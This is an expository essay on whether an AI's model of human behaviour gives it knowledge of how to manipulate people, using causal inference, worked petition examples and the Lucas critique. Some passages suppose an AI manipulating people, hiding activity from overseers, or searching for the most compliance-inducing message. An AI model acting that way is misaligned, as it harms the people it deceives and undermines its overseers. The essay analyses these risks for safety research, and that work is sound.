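# Predicting people and knowing how to change them: does modelling humans enable manipulation?

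## The argument that modelling humans enables manipulation, and the objection to it

In AI safety research, a human model is the part of a computer system that represents what people want, believe or do. Some systems have one because their designers built it in, for example by having a program learn a person's preferences from her choices. Others acquire one as a by-product of training. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and it cannot do this well without learning a good deal about the writers.

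Models of humans make AI systems useful, but some researchers think they also make them dangerous, because a system that can predict people accurately already has most of what it needs to manipulate them. Manipulation here means influencing people by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. Critics reply that predicting what people will do is a different ability from knowing what would make them act differently, and that the records from which a system learns to predict people may contain little about how to change their behaviour. If the critics are wrong, the decision to train on human data is itself a safety decision, whereas if they are right, more depends on what the system does after training and with whom.

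### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, urged caution about using human models in designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", a claim that people have disputed since.

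Part of their case is that modelling humans makes a system's output harder to check. Suppose that engineers ask an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They first test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with good supporting arguments. If the system knows about transport and nothing about its judges, a design that looks good to the judges probably looks good because it is good. A system that also models the judges can instead produce whatever they tend to approve of. Aiming for approval and aiming for a good design mostly lead to the same result, but when the results differ, the judges have no independent way to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past papers instead of the course material, so that higher marks reveal less about the student's grasp of the subject.

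The rest of the argument that bears on manipulation concerns mistakes in building the system. Engineers may misunderstand their own design or implement it badly, and end up with a system close to the one they intended but not the same. "Design space" is the set of all possible systems, arranged by how severely each deviates from the intended one. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system near the first AGI in this space to be safe. They argue that the nearby systems are worse when the intended one contains a lot of information about human preferences, because an error can cause that information to be used harmfully. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes a program minimise what its designers wanted it to maximise.

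Something like this happened at OpenAI while engineers were training the early language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The same bug flipped the sign of a second term in the formula, which kept the text fluent. The episode shows that a small edit can turn a system that serves its raters' preferences into one that violates them, though it did not involve manipulation.

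Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good psychological model of people would make it easier to hack into secure systems, hide activity from overseers and manipulate the overseers outright. A system could use such a model to infer what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook, and how they would respond if the system behaved differently. The later dispute is about the last of these inferences.

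Later discussion of the post raised another sense of "close", which is being hard to tell apart. An overseer who inspects a system's inner workings might easily distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but be unable to distinguish innocent reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. This could make a system hard to supervise even if it is many edits away from manipulation.

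Kumar and Garrabrant did not think their arguments were decisive. They conceded that human models are hard to avoid, since even a transit system has human passengers and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of the person who set it. They wanted more research on designs that do without human models. They observed that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seemed much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on text and video made by people, as large language models are.

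### Three premises

Packed into one sentence about design space, the argument is hard to assess. Spread out, it has three premises:

1. Training on human data gives a system an accurate model of how people behave.
2. Such a model contains knowledge of how people would respond to the system's possible outputs.
3. A small change would put that knowledge to use. The change might be a different objective, a bug, or an added search through possible outputs for the one with the best predicted result.

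Few people dispute premise 1, provided that "accurate" means accurate at forecasting behaviour of the kind found in the training data.

Premise 3 concerns motives and design: what the system optimises, which components its engineers add, and how carefully they check. For example, engineers could add a search with a few lines of code that take a hundred candidate messages, query the model for the chance that the recipient complies with each, and send the message with the highest score. Premise 3 covers whether anybody would build this, or whether training might produce something like it without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system can have an incentive to influence people, meaning that this would raise its reward during training, and still not act on the incentive because it lacks the data, training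 or capacity. Whether the search would actually find messages that work is a matter for premise 2, which is the premise tested from here on.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook because it sounds like a restatement of premise 1. Recent work still goes from one to the other without acknowledging the inference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could craft maximally persuasive content, since it would know which arguments, appeals and framings work best on that user. The paper cites two earlier studies at this point, and the danger may well be real. But it is possible to know what someone is like without knowing what would move them. A biographer may know a senator's convictions, vanities and debts in detail and have no idea which letter would change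 her vote.

### The police data scientist

An early commenter on the post objected that the sentence about design space sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined Taylor, a data scientist at a police department whose detectives waste time on crimes they never solve. Taylor wants to predict which crimes the detectives will solve by fitting a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns recorded facts into a probability, to the crime database. The commenter asked whether anyone should advise Taylor against this because the formula is too close in design space to a system that attempts the perfect crime.

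A formula can predict very well which burglaries will go unsolved and still be useless to a burglar who wants to keep a case unsolved. Suppose the police rarely solve bicycle thefts, so the formula gives a lower chance of a burglary being solved whenever a bicycle is among the stolen goods. A burglar who takes a bicycle along with the jewellery has not made the jewellery any harder to trace.

The example refutes the crudest version of the argument, which holds that any accurate model of human affairs is close to being a harmful agent. It does not refute a more serious version, because Taylor's formula is extremely narrow. The formula takes a fixed list of facts, forecasts a single yes-or-no outcome, and cannot represent a plan that is not already a column in the database. A general model of people, trained on a large share of what they have written, accepts any text as input, including a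 message that nobody has yet sent, and forecasts the reply. Taylor's formula also has no goal of its own and does not search over actions. It therefore falls short of the perfect criminal on both premise 2 and premise 3, and the example alone does not show which shortfall matters more.

The formula can also change the outcomes it predicts, even though nothing in it represents its own influence. If detectives drop the cases with low scores, some of those cases will stay unsolved because of the scores. This is a long way from committing crimes, but Liu, Raji, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, argue that decision systems designed for prediction amount to policy interventions once institutions deploy them.

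### Seeing and setting

The theory of causal inference has a precise description of what the bicycle-stealing burglar got wrong. The standard illustration uses the weather.

Someone in a windowless office can forecast rain by counting the umbrellas that colleagues bring in. Suppose one morning in three is dark, and everyone brings an umbrella on dark mornings and nobody does on bright ones. Rain follows 80 per cent of dark mornings and 5 per cent of bright ones, so the chance of rain on a day with umbrellas is 80 per cent. If the office manager starts handing everyone an umbrella at the door every morning, the chance of rain on a day with umbrellas becomes 30 per cent, the average over all mornings (one third of 80 plus two thirds of 5). The chance of rain would also be 30 per cent if the manager took everyone's umbrella away every morning.

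This example illustrates most of the terms used later. The office worker's tally is passive data, a record of umbrellas and rain that the worker collected without choosing or varying anything. The 80 per cent is an observational prediction, an estimate of how likely an outcome Y is when X is seen to occur, written P(Y | X). The manager's handout is an intervention, written do(X), which sets X from outside regardless of what would normally determine it. The 30 per cent is therefore P(Y | do(X)), and knowing that figure is interventional knowledge. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between applying the intervention and not applying it, which here is 30 minus 30, or zero. The dark sky is a confounder, a common cause of umbrellas and rain that makes them occur together although neither causes the other. A causal model represents what depends on what, in this case that umbrellas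 and rain both depend on the sky, and can be used to predict the results of interventions as well as observations.

The umbrella example can make the error look sillier than it is, because everyone already knows that umbrellas do not cause rain. But they don't know it from the tally. Someone who had only the tally and believed that umbrellas cause rain would find nothing in it to contradict the belief. A proof shows that this point holds quite generally.

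Which kind of knowledge a decision needs depends on the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policy maker who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first must know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs only a forecast. They express the contrast in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. Then the gain from a little more of the action is

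dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y · ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term is the direct benefit of acting, given how things will turn out anyway, and computing it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the benefit that comes from changing how things turn out, and computing it requires knowing the effect of X₀ on Y. The second term is zero for umbrellas, which have no effect on rain, and the first is zero for rain dances, which have no direct benefit. The paper's example is hip and knee replacement, a painful operation that is pointless for a patient who will die within the year. A surgeon can identify such patients by predicting death, without knowing how to prevent it.

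Applied to people, the formula separates two ways of exploiting them. A pickpocket who has worked out which commuters doze off on the evening train relies on the first term, because he profits from their behaviour without changing it. A salesman who wants a hesitant customer to sign must deal with the second, because he needs her to do something she otherwise would not. Manipulation is exploitation of this second kind. Accurate forecasts of people can still be quite harmful in the pickpocket's way, and the objection to premise 2 is compatible with this.

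### The objection to premise 2

With these terms in hand, the objection is a short argument of its own:

- (a) Passive data yield observational prediction: how likely a response is when a certain message is seen to occur.
- (b) Manipulation needs interventional knowledge of the system's own outputs: how likely the response is when the system itself sends the message.
- (c) Observational prediction does not supply interventional knowledge.

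A system could therefore forecast people very well and still lack the knowledge of its effects that premise 2 attributes to it. But the argument shows only that premise 1 does not guarantee this knowledge, and such a system could still have it.

Suppose the search program described earlier is used to fill a dinner table, and it scores a hundred possible messages by how often, in a large archive of letters, the recipient turned up. "Looking forward to seeing you on Friday" could well score highest, because hosts write that to people who have already accepted. The acceptance is a confounder, since it leads to both the message and the guest's attendance. The same words would probably get a puzzled reply from someone who declined last week. A model that has the whole correspondence as input can allow for the acceptance, but it would have more trouble with a cause that was never written down,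 such as a phone call the night before.

Step (c) rests on work by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into levels, with seeing at the bottom and doing above it, and holds that passive observation cannot settle questions about doing "regardless of how big the data". His example is predicting what would happen if a shop doubled its prices. Its sales records may include earlier times when the price was that high, but customers may have had different reasons for buying then, so the records are a safe guide only if the same market conditions return exactly. Pearl's assessment of what learning machines could do in 2018 is now dated, but *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats his logical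 point for current systems and attributes the barrier to mathematics rather than a shortage of data or model capacity. Both papers say the barrier stands on the condition that there are no further causal assumptions or knowledge, and much of the disagreement about language models is about whether that condition holds for them.

Step (b) would be just as true of persuasion, which means changing someone's belief or choice by communication, whether honest or not, because an honest advocate also has to know what effect her words will have. Manipulation is a narrower concept, and its definition is disputed. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus, and accounts differ even on whether it requires intent. The distinction matters for reading the evidence, because most experiments measure persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of research on the risks of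 general-purpose AI, these studies generally record how far people agree with a statement before and after they read AI-generated text or talk with a chatbot. In one study in the review, with 2,190 participants, three rounds of conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. One transcript shows persuasion by good argument. The model GPT-4 explains to someone who doubts the official account of the 11 September attacks that steel can fail without melting, since it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius.

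Some evaluations do not make this distinction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats any significant shift of opinion, in people or in other AI models, as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates between 82.2 and 98.8 per cent for eight leading models. On that measure, the lesson about steel would count as manipulation just as a swindle would. Such results are relevant to premise 2 because they concern how a system's outputs affect an audience, but they are weak evidence of manipulation.

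Step (b) is also open to doubt, because a system might repeat whatever earned it reward before, or reproduce manipulative habits of speech from its training text, without representing why they work. But the two most direct replies to the objection keep (b) and propose a source for the missing knowledge.

One reply is that larger models trained on more text could overcome the objection. Unlike a tally of umbrellas, human writing discusses causes. It includes reports of experiments, sales manuals, advice columns and accounts of failed courtships. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it by reading rather than by running a trial. If a model can learn the effects of words in the same way, then (c) fails for this kind of text, even though the text is passive data for the model.

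The other reply is that models can learn from interaction. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a short forum post, starts from much the same premise as the objection, that a language model learns to predict a fixed collection of text but in use has to deal with people. According to the post, the model therefore needs to know the consequences of its own actions, P(X | do(A)), and could learn them from ongoing exchanges with users and the world. A chatbot that sends a message and then trains on the answer chooses X itself and observes Y. For such a system, (a), (b) and (c) may all be true and still give no protection against manipulation, because its data are no longer passive.

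## Why a perfect forecast can leave effects undetermined

Step (c) of the objection holds that predicting people from observation does not tell you what an intervention would do. In the umbrella example, everyone already knows the right answer. In an invented petition campaign, nobody could know it beforehand, and the example shows how wide the gap between predicting behaviour and knowing an intervention's effects can be, even with the best possible forecasts.

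### Two worlds with the same records

In World A, a campaigner wants people to sign a petition. Half of them are wavering and half are settled in its favour. She can tell which group each person is in by talking to them, but she never writes it down. Settled people hardly need persuading, so she sends her message to 80 per cent of the wavering and 20 per cent of the settled. The message raises the share who sign from 20 to 40 per cent among the wavering and from 80 to 90 per cent among the settled.

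Let X = 1 mean that a person got the message, X = 0 that she did not, and Y that she signed. For 1,000 people the numbers come out like this:

| | Got the message | of whom signed | Got no message | of whom signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 400 | 160 | 100 | 20 |
| Settled | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Everyone | 500 | 250 | 500 | 340 |

The campaign's records contain only the bottom row. From it,

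P(Y | X = 1) = 250/500 = 0.50
P(Y | X = 0) = 340/500 = 0.68

The message made everyone more likely to sign, but people who got it signed less often than people who did not. This happened because wavering people made up four-fifths of those who got the message and one-fifth of those who did not. Wavering is a confounder because it made people both more likely to get the message and less likely to sign.

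If the campaigner sends the message to all 1,000, 40 per cent of the wavering and 90 per cent of the settled sign, so the total is 200 + 450 = 650. If she sends it to nobody, 100 + 400 = 500 sign. So P(Y | do(X = 1)) is 0.65, P(Y | do(X = 0)) is 0.50, and the true average treatment effect is +0.15.

World B has no wavering or settled people. The campaigner tosses a coin for each person and sends the message on heads. The message irritates people and lowers their chance of signing from 0.68 to 0.50, an effect of −0.18. Of 1,000 people, 500 get the message and 250 of them sign, while 340 of the other 500 sign.

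As in World A, 250 people got the message and signed, 250 got it and did not sign, 340 signed without getting it, and 160 neither got it nor signed. The joint distribution of X and Y is therefore the same in both worlds.

A perfect forecaster would know these proportions exactly. It would predict a 50 per cent chance of signing for someone who got the message and 68 per cent for someone who didn't. No forecaster using only X could do better in either world. If it had to answer yes or no, it would be correct for 590 of 1,000 people in both World A and World B. Accuracy scores therefore cannot be used to determine which world the forecaster is in, or whether the message helps or harms.

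The difference matters once somebody acts. At present, 590 people sign. A campaigner who treats the forecasts as the message's effects will stop sending it. Signatures will then fall to 500 in World A but rise to 680 in World B. If she instead sends the message to everyone, she will get 650 signatures in World A and 500 in World B.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that such pairs of worlds are not rare. Its Causal Hierarchy Theorem formalises Pearl's levels of seeing and doing, and a third level above them, imagining.

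The theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of background factors with their probabilities, recorded variables, and a rule for each recorded variable that computes its value from the background factors and the other variables. In World A, the trait of wavering is a background factor. The rule for X depends on the trait, and the rule for Y depends on both the trait and X. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the rule for X with the value 1 and leaves every other rule unchanged. Running the original model gives the probabilities for seeing, and running it with a replaced rule gives the probabilities for doing. Imagining compares the same person under different settings, such as by asking whether a woman who got the message and signed would have signed without it.

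Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level *collapses* to a lower one, for a given causal model, if every model that matches the given model on the lower level also matches it on the higher. Knowing the lower level is then enough to answer every question about the higher one. According to the theorem, the levels stay distinct for almost all causal models. "Almost all" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. A pin stuck at random into a map of France has zero chance of landing exactly on the Greenwich meridian, even though the meridian crosses the map. Similarly, a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero chance of being one with a collapse.

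The exceptions all concern the step from doing to imagining, where, for example, a fully deterministic system allows collapse. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, so the result holds there even though the real world was not drawn at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) separately states this stronger result, that without assumptions the observational probabilities never determine all the interventional ones.

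The proof constructs a twin for any model. If the recorded variables are correlated, the twin has a single hidden factor that determines all of them. In the petition example, the twin is a World C with four types of people. Of the population, 25 per cent are bound to get the message and sign, 25 per cent to get it and not sign, 34 per cent to sign without getting it, and 16 per cent to do neither. The records match those of the other two worlds, but in World C the message has no effect on whether anyone signs.

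The records do rule out some effects. If everyone got the message, the 500 people who actually received it would behave as before, giving 250 signatures, and the other 500 could add anywhere from 0 to 500. The total would be between 250 and 750. By the same reasoning, between 340 and 840 people would sign if nobody got the message. The effect therefore lies between −0.59 and +0.41. For any table of two yes-or-no variables, this range is exactly 1 wide and includes zero, so the table alone can never even show whether an effect is positive or negative.

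Recording one more variable is not always enough to determine a treatment's effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who are naturally resistant to the disease it treats. About 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of untreated ones. Yet if the doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 per cent would. The records include blood pressure as well as treatment and survival, but another model, in which the drug has no influence on survival, reproduces them exactly.

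A lack of correlation also does not show a lack of effect. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, with a quarter of patients in each of the four combinations. These data fit a model in which the treatment does nothing. They also fit a model in which giving everyone the treatment would raise recovery from a half to three-quarters, but would help only patients who did not originally get it. A manipulator who searched passive data only for messages that correlate with compliance could therefore overlook messages that work.

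Experiments settle questions about doing but leave some questions about imagining open. If the campaigner in World A ran a trial on the wavering and found that the message raises signing from 20 to 40 per cent, two explanations would fit. The message may have won over 20 per cent and put off nobody, or won over 40 per cent and put off all of the 20 per cent who would have signed without it. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test, even with unlimited experiments, can verify an assumption strong enough to settle all questions of this kind. A manipulator can usually tolerate this uncertainty, because answers to questions about doing are enough to choose the message that gets the most signatures from people of a given kind.

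### More records and more flexible networks

Large AI models learn from far more data than any campaign keeps, but more records of the same variables only make the estimated proportions more exact, and the perfect forecaster already knew those proportions exactly. Data from a billion petition campaigns like the one in World A would give very precise estimates of 0.50 and 0.68 and still leave the effect undetermined. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing power wouldn't help either, because the limit doesn't depend on calculation time or memory.

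*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. In a specially constructed family of systems, a description of fixed length can be enough to answer every question about what will be observed, but answering the questions about what interventions would do takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data would not shrink this difference.

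A more flexible network does not solve this problem, and *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) explains why in a footnote. Any method that computes an effect from the observational distribution alone is a function of that distribution. Worlds A and B have the same observational distribution, but the effect is +0.15 in one and −0.18 in the other. A function returns only one value for each input, so it cannot give the correct effect in both worlds. Making a network larger changes which function it computes but does not remove this limitation.

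*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) examines whether neural networks can learn any causal model from the data it generates. A causal model is made of functions, and neural networks can approximate any function as closely as one likes, so they can represent the right model. They can also represent other models that produce the same observational data but imply different effects, and training on that data does not distinguish between them. Xia's remedy is to build causal assumptions into the network's structure.

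Even without hidden causes, records fail to determine an action's effects when the action takes people into situations that the records never contain. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit called the observational floor. In the worst case, any learner's error about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement about interventions between any two candidate models that fit the data perfectly. If some situations never occur in the data, this floor remains however many examples the learner sees.

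Their experiment used pictures of three handwritten digits in coloured ink, with the colour tracking the size of the digit. Image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited single digits so that colour and shape could point to different answers. The networks disagreed with the answer implied by shape on 26 per cent of the edits, as often as someone going by colour alone would. A test on unedited pictures could not have exposed this, because colour and shape always agree in them. Similarly, a system that successfully predicts replies to the usual messages may not be able to predict the reply when it composes a message unlike any in its archive.

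### When people respond to the policy

In both World A and World B, the message will work tomorrow as it did yesterday. With people, it may not. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic statement of this problem, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He did not dispute that the large statistical models of the economy forecast well, but he argued that the features that made them good at short-term forecasting "are unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

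These models described next year's economy as a function of this year's economy, the government's actions and a set of fixed coefficients θ, which economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the government's actions in the formula and kept θ the same. But θ summarises how people decide what to buy, produce and invest, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. The coefficients are therefore a function θ(λ) of the policy λ, and change when it does.

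Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Some economists had concluded that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price goes up they cannot be sure whether their goods have become more valuable or everything has become dearer, so they produce somewhat more. In simplified form,

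output − normal output = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as expected inflation stays constant, an economist who plots output against inflation will find a steady relation with slope b, and forecasts based on it will be accurate. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and the extra output disappears. The relation was real in the past data, but it fails because the government tries to exploit it.

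The error can be large. An investment tax credit gives firms much more reason to invest quickly if they expect it to end soon. Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit would have about seven times the effect economists would predict if they treated it as permanent. For a credit that averages one year on and five years off, the effect would be about 4.5 times the prediction.

For manipulation, the critique adds a difficulty that the two worlds leave out. Suppose the campaigner learns the true effect, +0.15. That figure describes people who received her message at a certain rate and thought of it in a certain way. If she starts sending it to everyone every week, they may begin to delete it. Lucas argues that the effects of policies that rely on "fooling" consumers are especially hard to forecast, because no one can say when or how people will catch on.

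The Lucas critique has less force where people have nothing to adapt to. Someone who gets one well-chosen message from a sender whose strategy she knows nothing about is unlikely to change her habits before she replies. Lucas accepted that the problem seldom matters for short-term forecasts, and that economists can predict the effects of policies that follow a stable rule everybody understands. Keynesian economists also doubted that such shifts in behaviour explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. So the critique is a stronger reason to expect manipulative knowledge to go out of date, especially when a system uses it on many people for a long time, than to expect a single attempt to fail.

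### A language model that misreads a price

The confusion of seeing with doing also occurs in language models. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested whether a model could stand in for shoppers in a pricing experiment. They gave each of 40 supermarket products, including Coca-Cola, toilet paper and cat food, 11 evenly spaced prices from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 50 times whether it would buy the product. They put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans, with a random price for each product.

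The human demand curve sloped downwards, as expected. The simulated curve was an inverted U, so over part of the price range the simulated shoppers became more willing to buy as the price rose. The curve kept its shape when Gui and Toubia excluded the price of zero, which could have confused the model.

To find out why, they had the model fill in details that the question had left open. When the stated price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival brand, and a longer time until the product's expiry date. These inferences are sensible in real shops, where a high price often indicates an expensive shop or a fresher product, but they are mistakes in an experiment, because the experimenter changes only the price.

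Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product costs $8. Do you buy it?" can mean "what do customers do when the price happens to be $8?", which is P(Y | X), or "what would they do if someone set the price to $8?", which is P(Y | do(X)). These questions have different answers, so if a user words them identically, any model that gets one right will get the other wrong, however advanced it is.

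Adding detail to the question helped only up to a point. Giving the simulated shoppers an age, income and occupation improved the curve. But when Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a rival cola, the simulated shoppers, unlike real ones, bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. In a related test with 14 background facts about each person, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase probability was 0.225. Adding one more fact, how easily the person parts with money, reduced the gap to 0.097. Adding another 15 traits raised it to 0.193, perhaps because the model gives too much weight to whatever the question mentions.

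Telling the model about the experiment, including that the price had been drawn at random, worked more consistently. This reduced the error in every OpenAI model tested, by anything from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.532 to 0.397. So the model contained some information about how shoppers respond to a price that somebody sets, which the original question had failed to draw out. But an average error of about 40 percentage points is still very large.

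Training on experimental results helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained the model further on their survey answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. Its error dropped to 0.134, and to 0.113 when the training and test questions both explained that the prices were random. They then added records of Amazon purchases, passive data that contain no cases of people deciding against a product. The error rose to 0.233 without the explanation and was 0.120 with it. The extra data about shoppers made the model much worse at predicting the effect of a price unless the questions showed which data came from an experiment.

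People in the benchmark reported what they would buy but spent no money, and we can infer little about today's much stronger models from the size of the errors. But the argument about ambiguity does not depend on the model, and it applies to the search program that made the mistake with the dinner invitations. The programmer has to make sure that such a program predicts what would happen if the system sent the message.

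### What the theorem leaves open

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, without causal assumptions, no amount of observational data can guarantee that a forecaster's beliefs about effects are correct. A forecaster may still know the effects, or be right about them without justification. Someone in World B who treats the forecasts as effects will correctly conclude that the message lowers signing by 18 points. Her decisions will be as good as if her data justified that conclusion, although they do not. A system that reasoned this carelessly would manipulate people successfully wherever the forecasts happened to match the effects, and the theorem does not establish how often they do.

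The theorem also does not establish how large the errors are in practice. *The Causal Description Gap* concludes only that, in worst-case families of systems, predictive training alone need not produce competence about interventions. Finding out how well existing models forecast the results of real experiments on people requires measurement.

The condition about assumptions is the most important. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarises it as "no causes in, no causes out", but her adage doesn't specify where the causal assumptions must come from. They might come from an engineer, from the design of a network or, for a language model, from text in which people explain what they did and why. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) stresses that correct causal assumptions are also not enough to determine effects if the observational probabilities are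 wrong. For example, somebody who knows the causal structure of World A perfectly but thinks that nine people in ten are wavering will put the effect at +0.19.

With both, passive data can be enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) notes that data collected by observation alone may sometimes answer questions about the effects of actions. In World A, if the campaigner had written down who was wavering, and nothing else had influenced both her choice of recipients and their decision to sign, anyone could have worked out the +0.15 from her records without sending another message.

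## When passive records do reveal what would change behaviour

Statisticians call the calculation that recovers the +0.15 from such notes adjustment. It finds the signing rate within each kind of person and then averages over the kinds. If C is the recorded confounder, here whether someone is wavering or settled, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_c P(Y | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c)

Half of the people in World A are wavering and half are settled, so

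P(Y | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65
P(Y | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50

The observational prediction uses the same signing rates with different weights. Four-fifths of the people who got the message were wavering, so the predicted signing rate among recipients is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50. Those weights reflect the campaigner's choice of recipients, and adjustment replaces them with each group's share of the whole population.

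*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, explains that writing can stand in for a confounder that nobody measured. If the campaigner had emailed a friend about who sounded unsure, an analyst could adjust for what the emails reveal. The method depends on how accurately the text reveals the confounder.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) sets out three assumptions behind the formula. One is that among people with the same C, nothing else influenced both who got the message and who signed. The records cannot confirm this. Another is that everyone who got the message got the same version. If some got a friendly version and others a brusque one, and nobody recorded which, the +0.15 mixes the two effects and may not match either.

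The remaining assumption is overlap, which means that some people of each kind got the message and some did not. Suppose the campaigner had sent it to every wavering person and to no settled one. Her notes would be complete, but they would include no wavering people who hadn't received the message, so she could not tell from them how many of the wavering would have signed anyway.

An experiment at DeepMind shows what adjustment can reveal and why it needs overlap. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, studied a program that had learned to find a reward pill in a T-shaped maze. In its training mazes, the floor was sand whenever the pill was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right. When the pill was on the left, the program went left 99.6 per cent of the time. After adjustment for the type of floor, the figure fell to 53.6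 per cent, because the program was mostly following the floor. Recordings from the training mazes could not have produced the second figure, because none had a grass floor with the pill on the left, so the researchers had to move the pill themselves.

### Experiments that somebody else ran

In World B, the campaigner tossed a coin for each person, so no adjustment is needed. The coin is unrelated to anyone's willingness to sign, which means the raw difference, 0.50 minus 0.68, is the effect. World A's records look identical, so an analyst needs to know about the coin to draw this conclusion about World B.

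Company logs and published studies contain many such experiments. A learner that had no part in them can still use these passive records to learn the effects of interventions, but it has to know which records came from an experiment. When Gui and Toubia mixed ordinary purchase records with experimental ones without labelling which were which, their model became much worse at predicting the effect of a price.

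Sometimes circumstances sort people into groups almost as randomly as a coin toss would. Economists call this a natural experiment. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes several in advertising. Companies plan their Super Bowl advertisements nationally, many months ahead, but more people in a city watch the game if the local team is in it. The team's success therefore changes how many people there see an advertisement, for reasons unrelated to how much they like the brand. Similarly, when advertisers bid almost the same amount for a place in search results, something close to chance decides which of them gets the higher position.

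The same paper reports a case in which passive records led to successful influence. A casino had used customers' past gambling to decide who received promotions. Because the researchers knew the casino's rule, they could correct for it and estimate from old records how different customers responded to offers. They used these estimates to divide customers into groups, and in a field experiment, a targeting policy based partly on the groups earned more than the alternatives.

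So passive data can sometimes teach a system how to change people's behaviour. But natural experiments take work to find, and they cover only the choices that chance varied. Data on Super Bowl audiences can show what a Super Bowl advertisement does, but very little about how a private message would affect a lonely customer.

### What the records show without assumptions

If the analyst knows neither the confounder nor how the campaigner chose recipients, the records still limit the effect to between −0.59 and +0.41. The general rule, which goes back to work by James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990, is

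P(X = x, Y) ≤ P(Y | do(X = x)) ≤ P(X = x, Y) + 1 − P(X = x)

It gives the same ranges as the earlier count of signatures, 0.25 to 0.75 if everyone gets the message and 0.34 to 0.84 if nobody does. The width of each range is the share of people for whom x did not happen. The range for a message's result is therefore five percentage points wide if 95 per cent of people got it, and runs from 0 to 1 if nobody did.

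A modest assumption can narrow the range a great deal. If the message never puts anyone off signing, the effect lies between 0 and +0.41, which rules out World B. The analyst has to get that assumption from outside the records.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) extend this reasoning to predicting what an agent will do in a situation it has not met before. Their agents are AI systems and the observers are people. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that it is right about the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer watched it.

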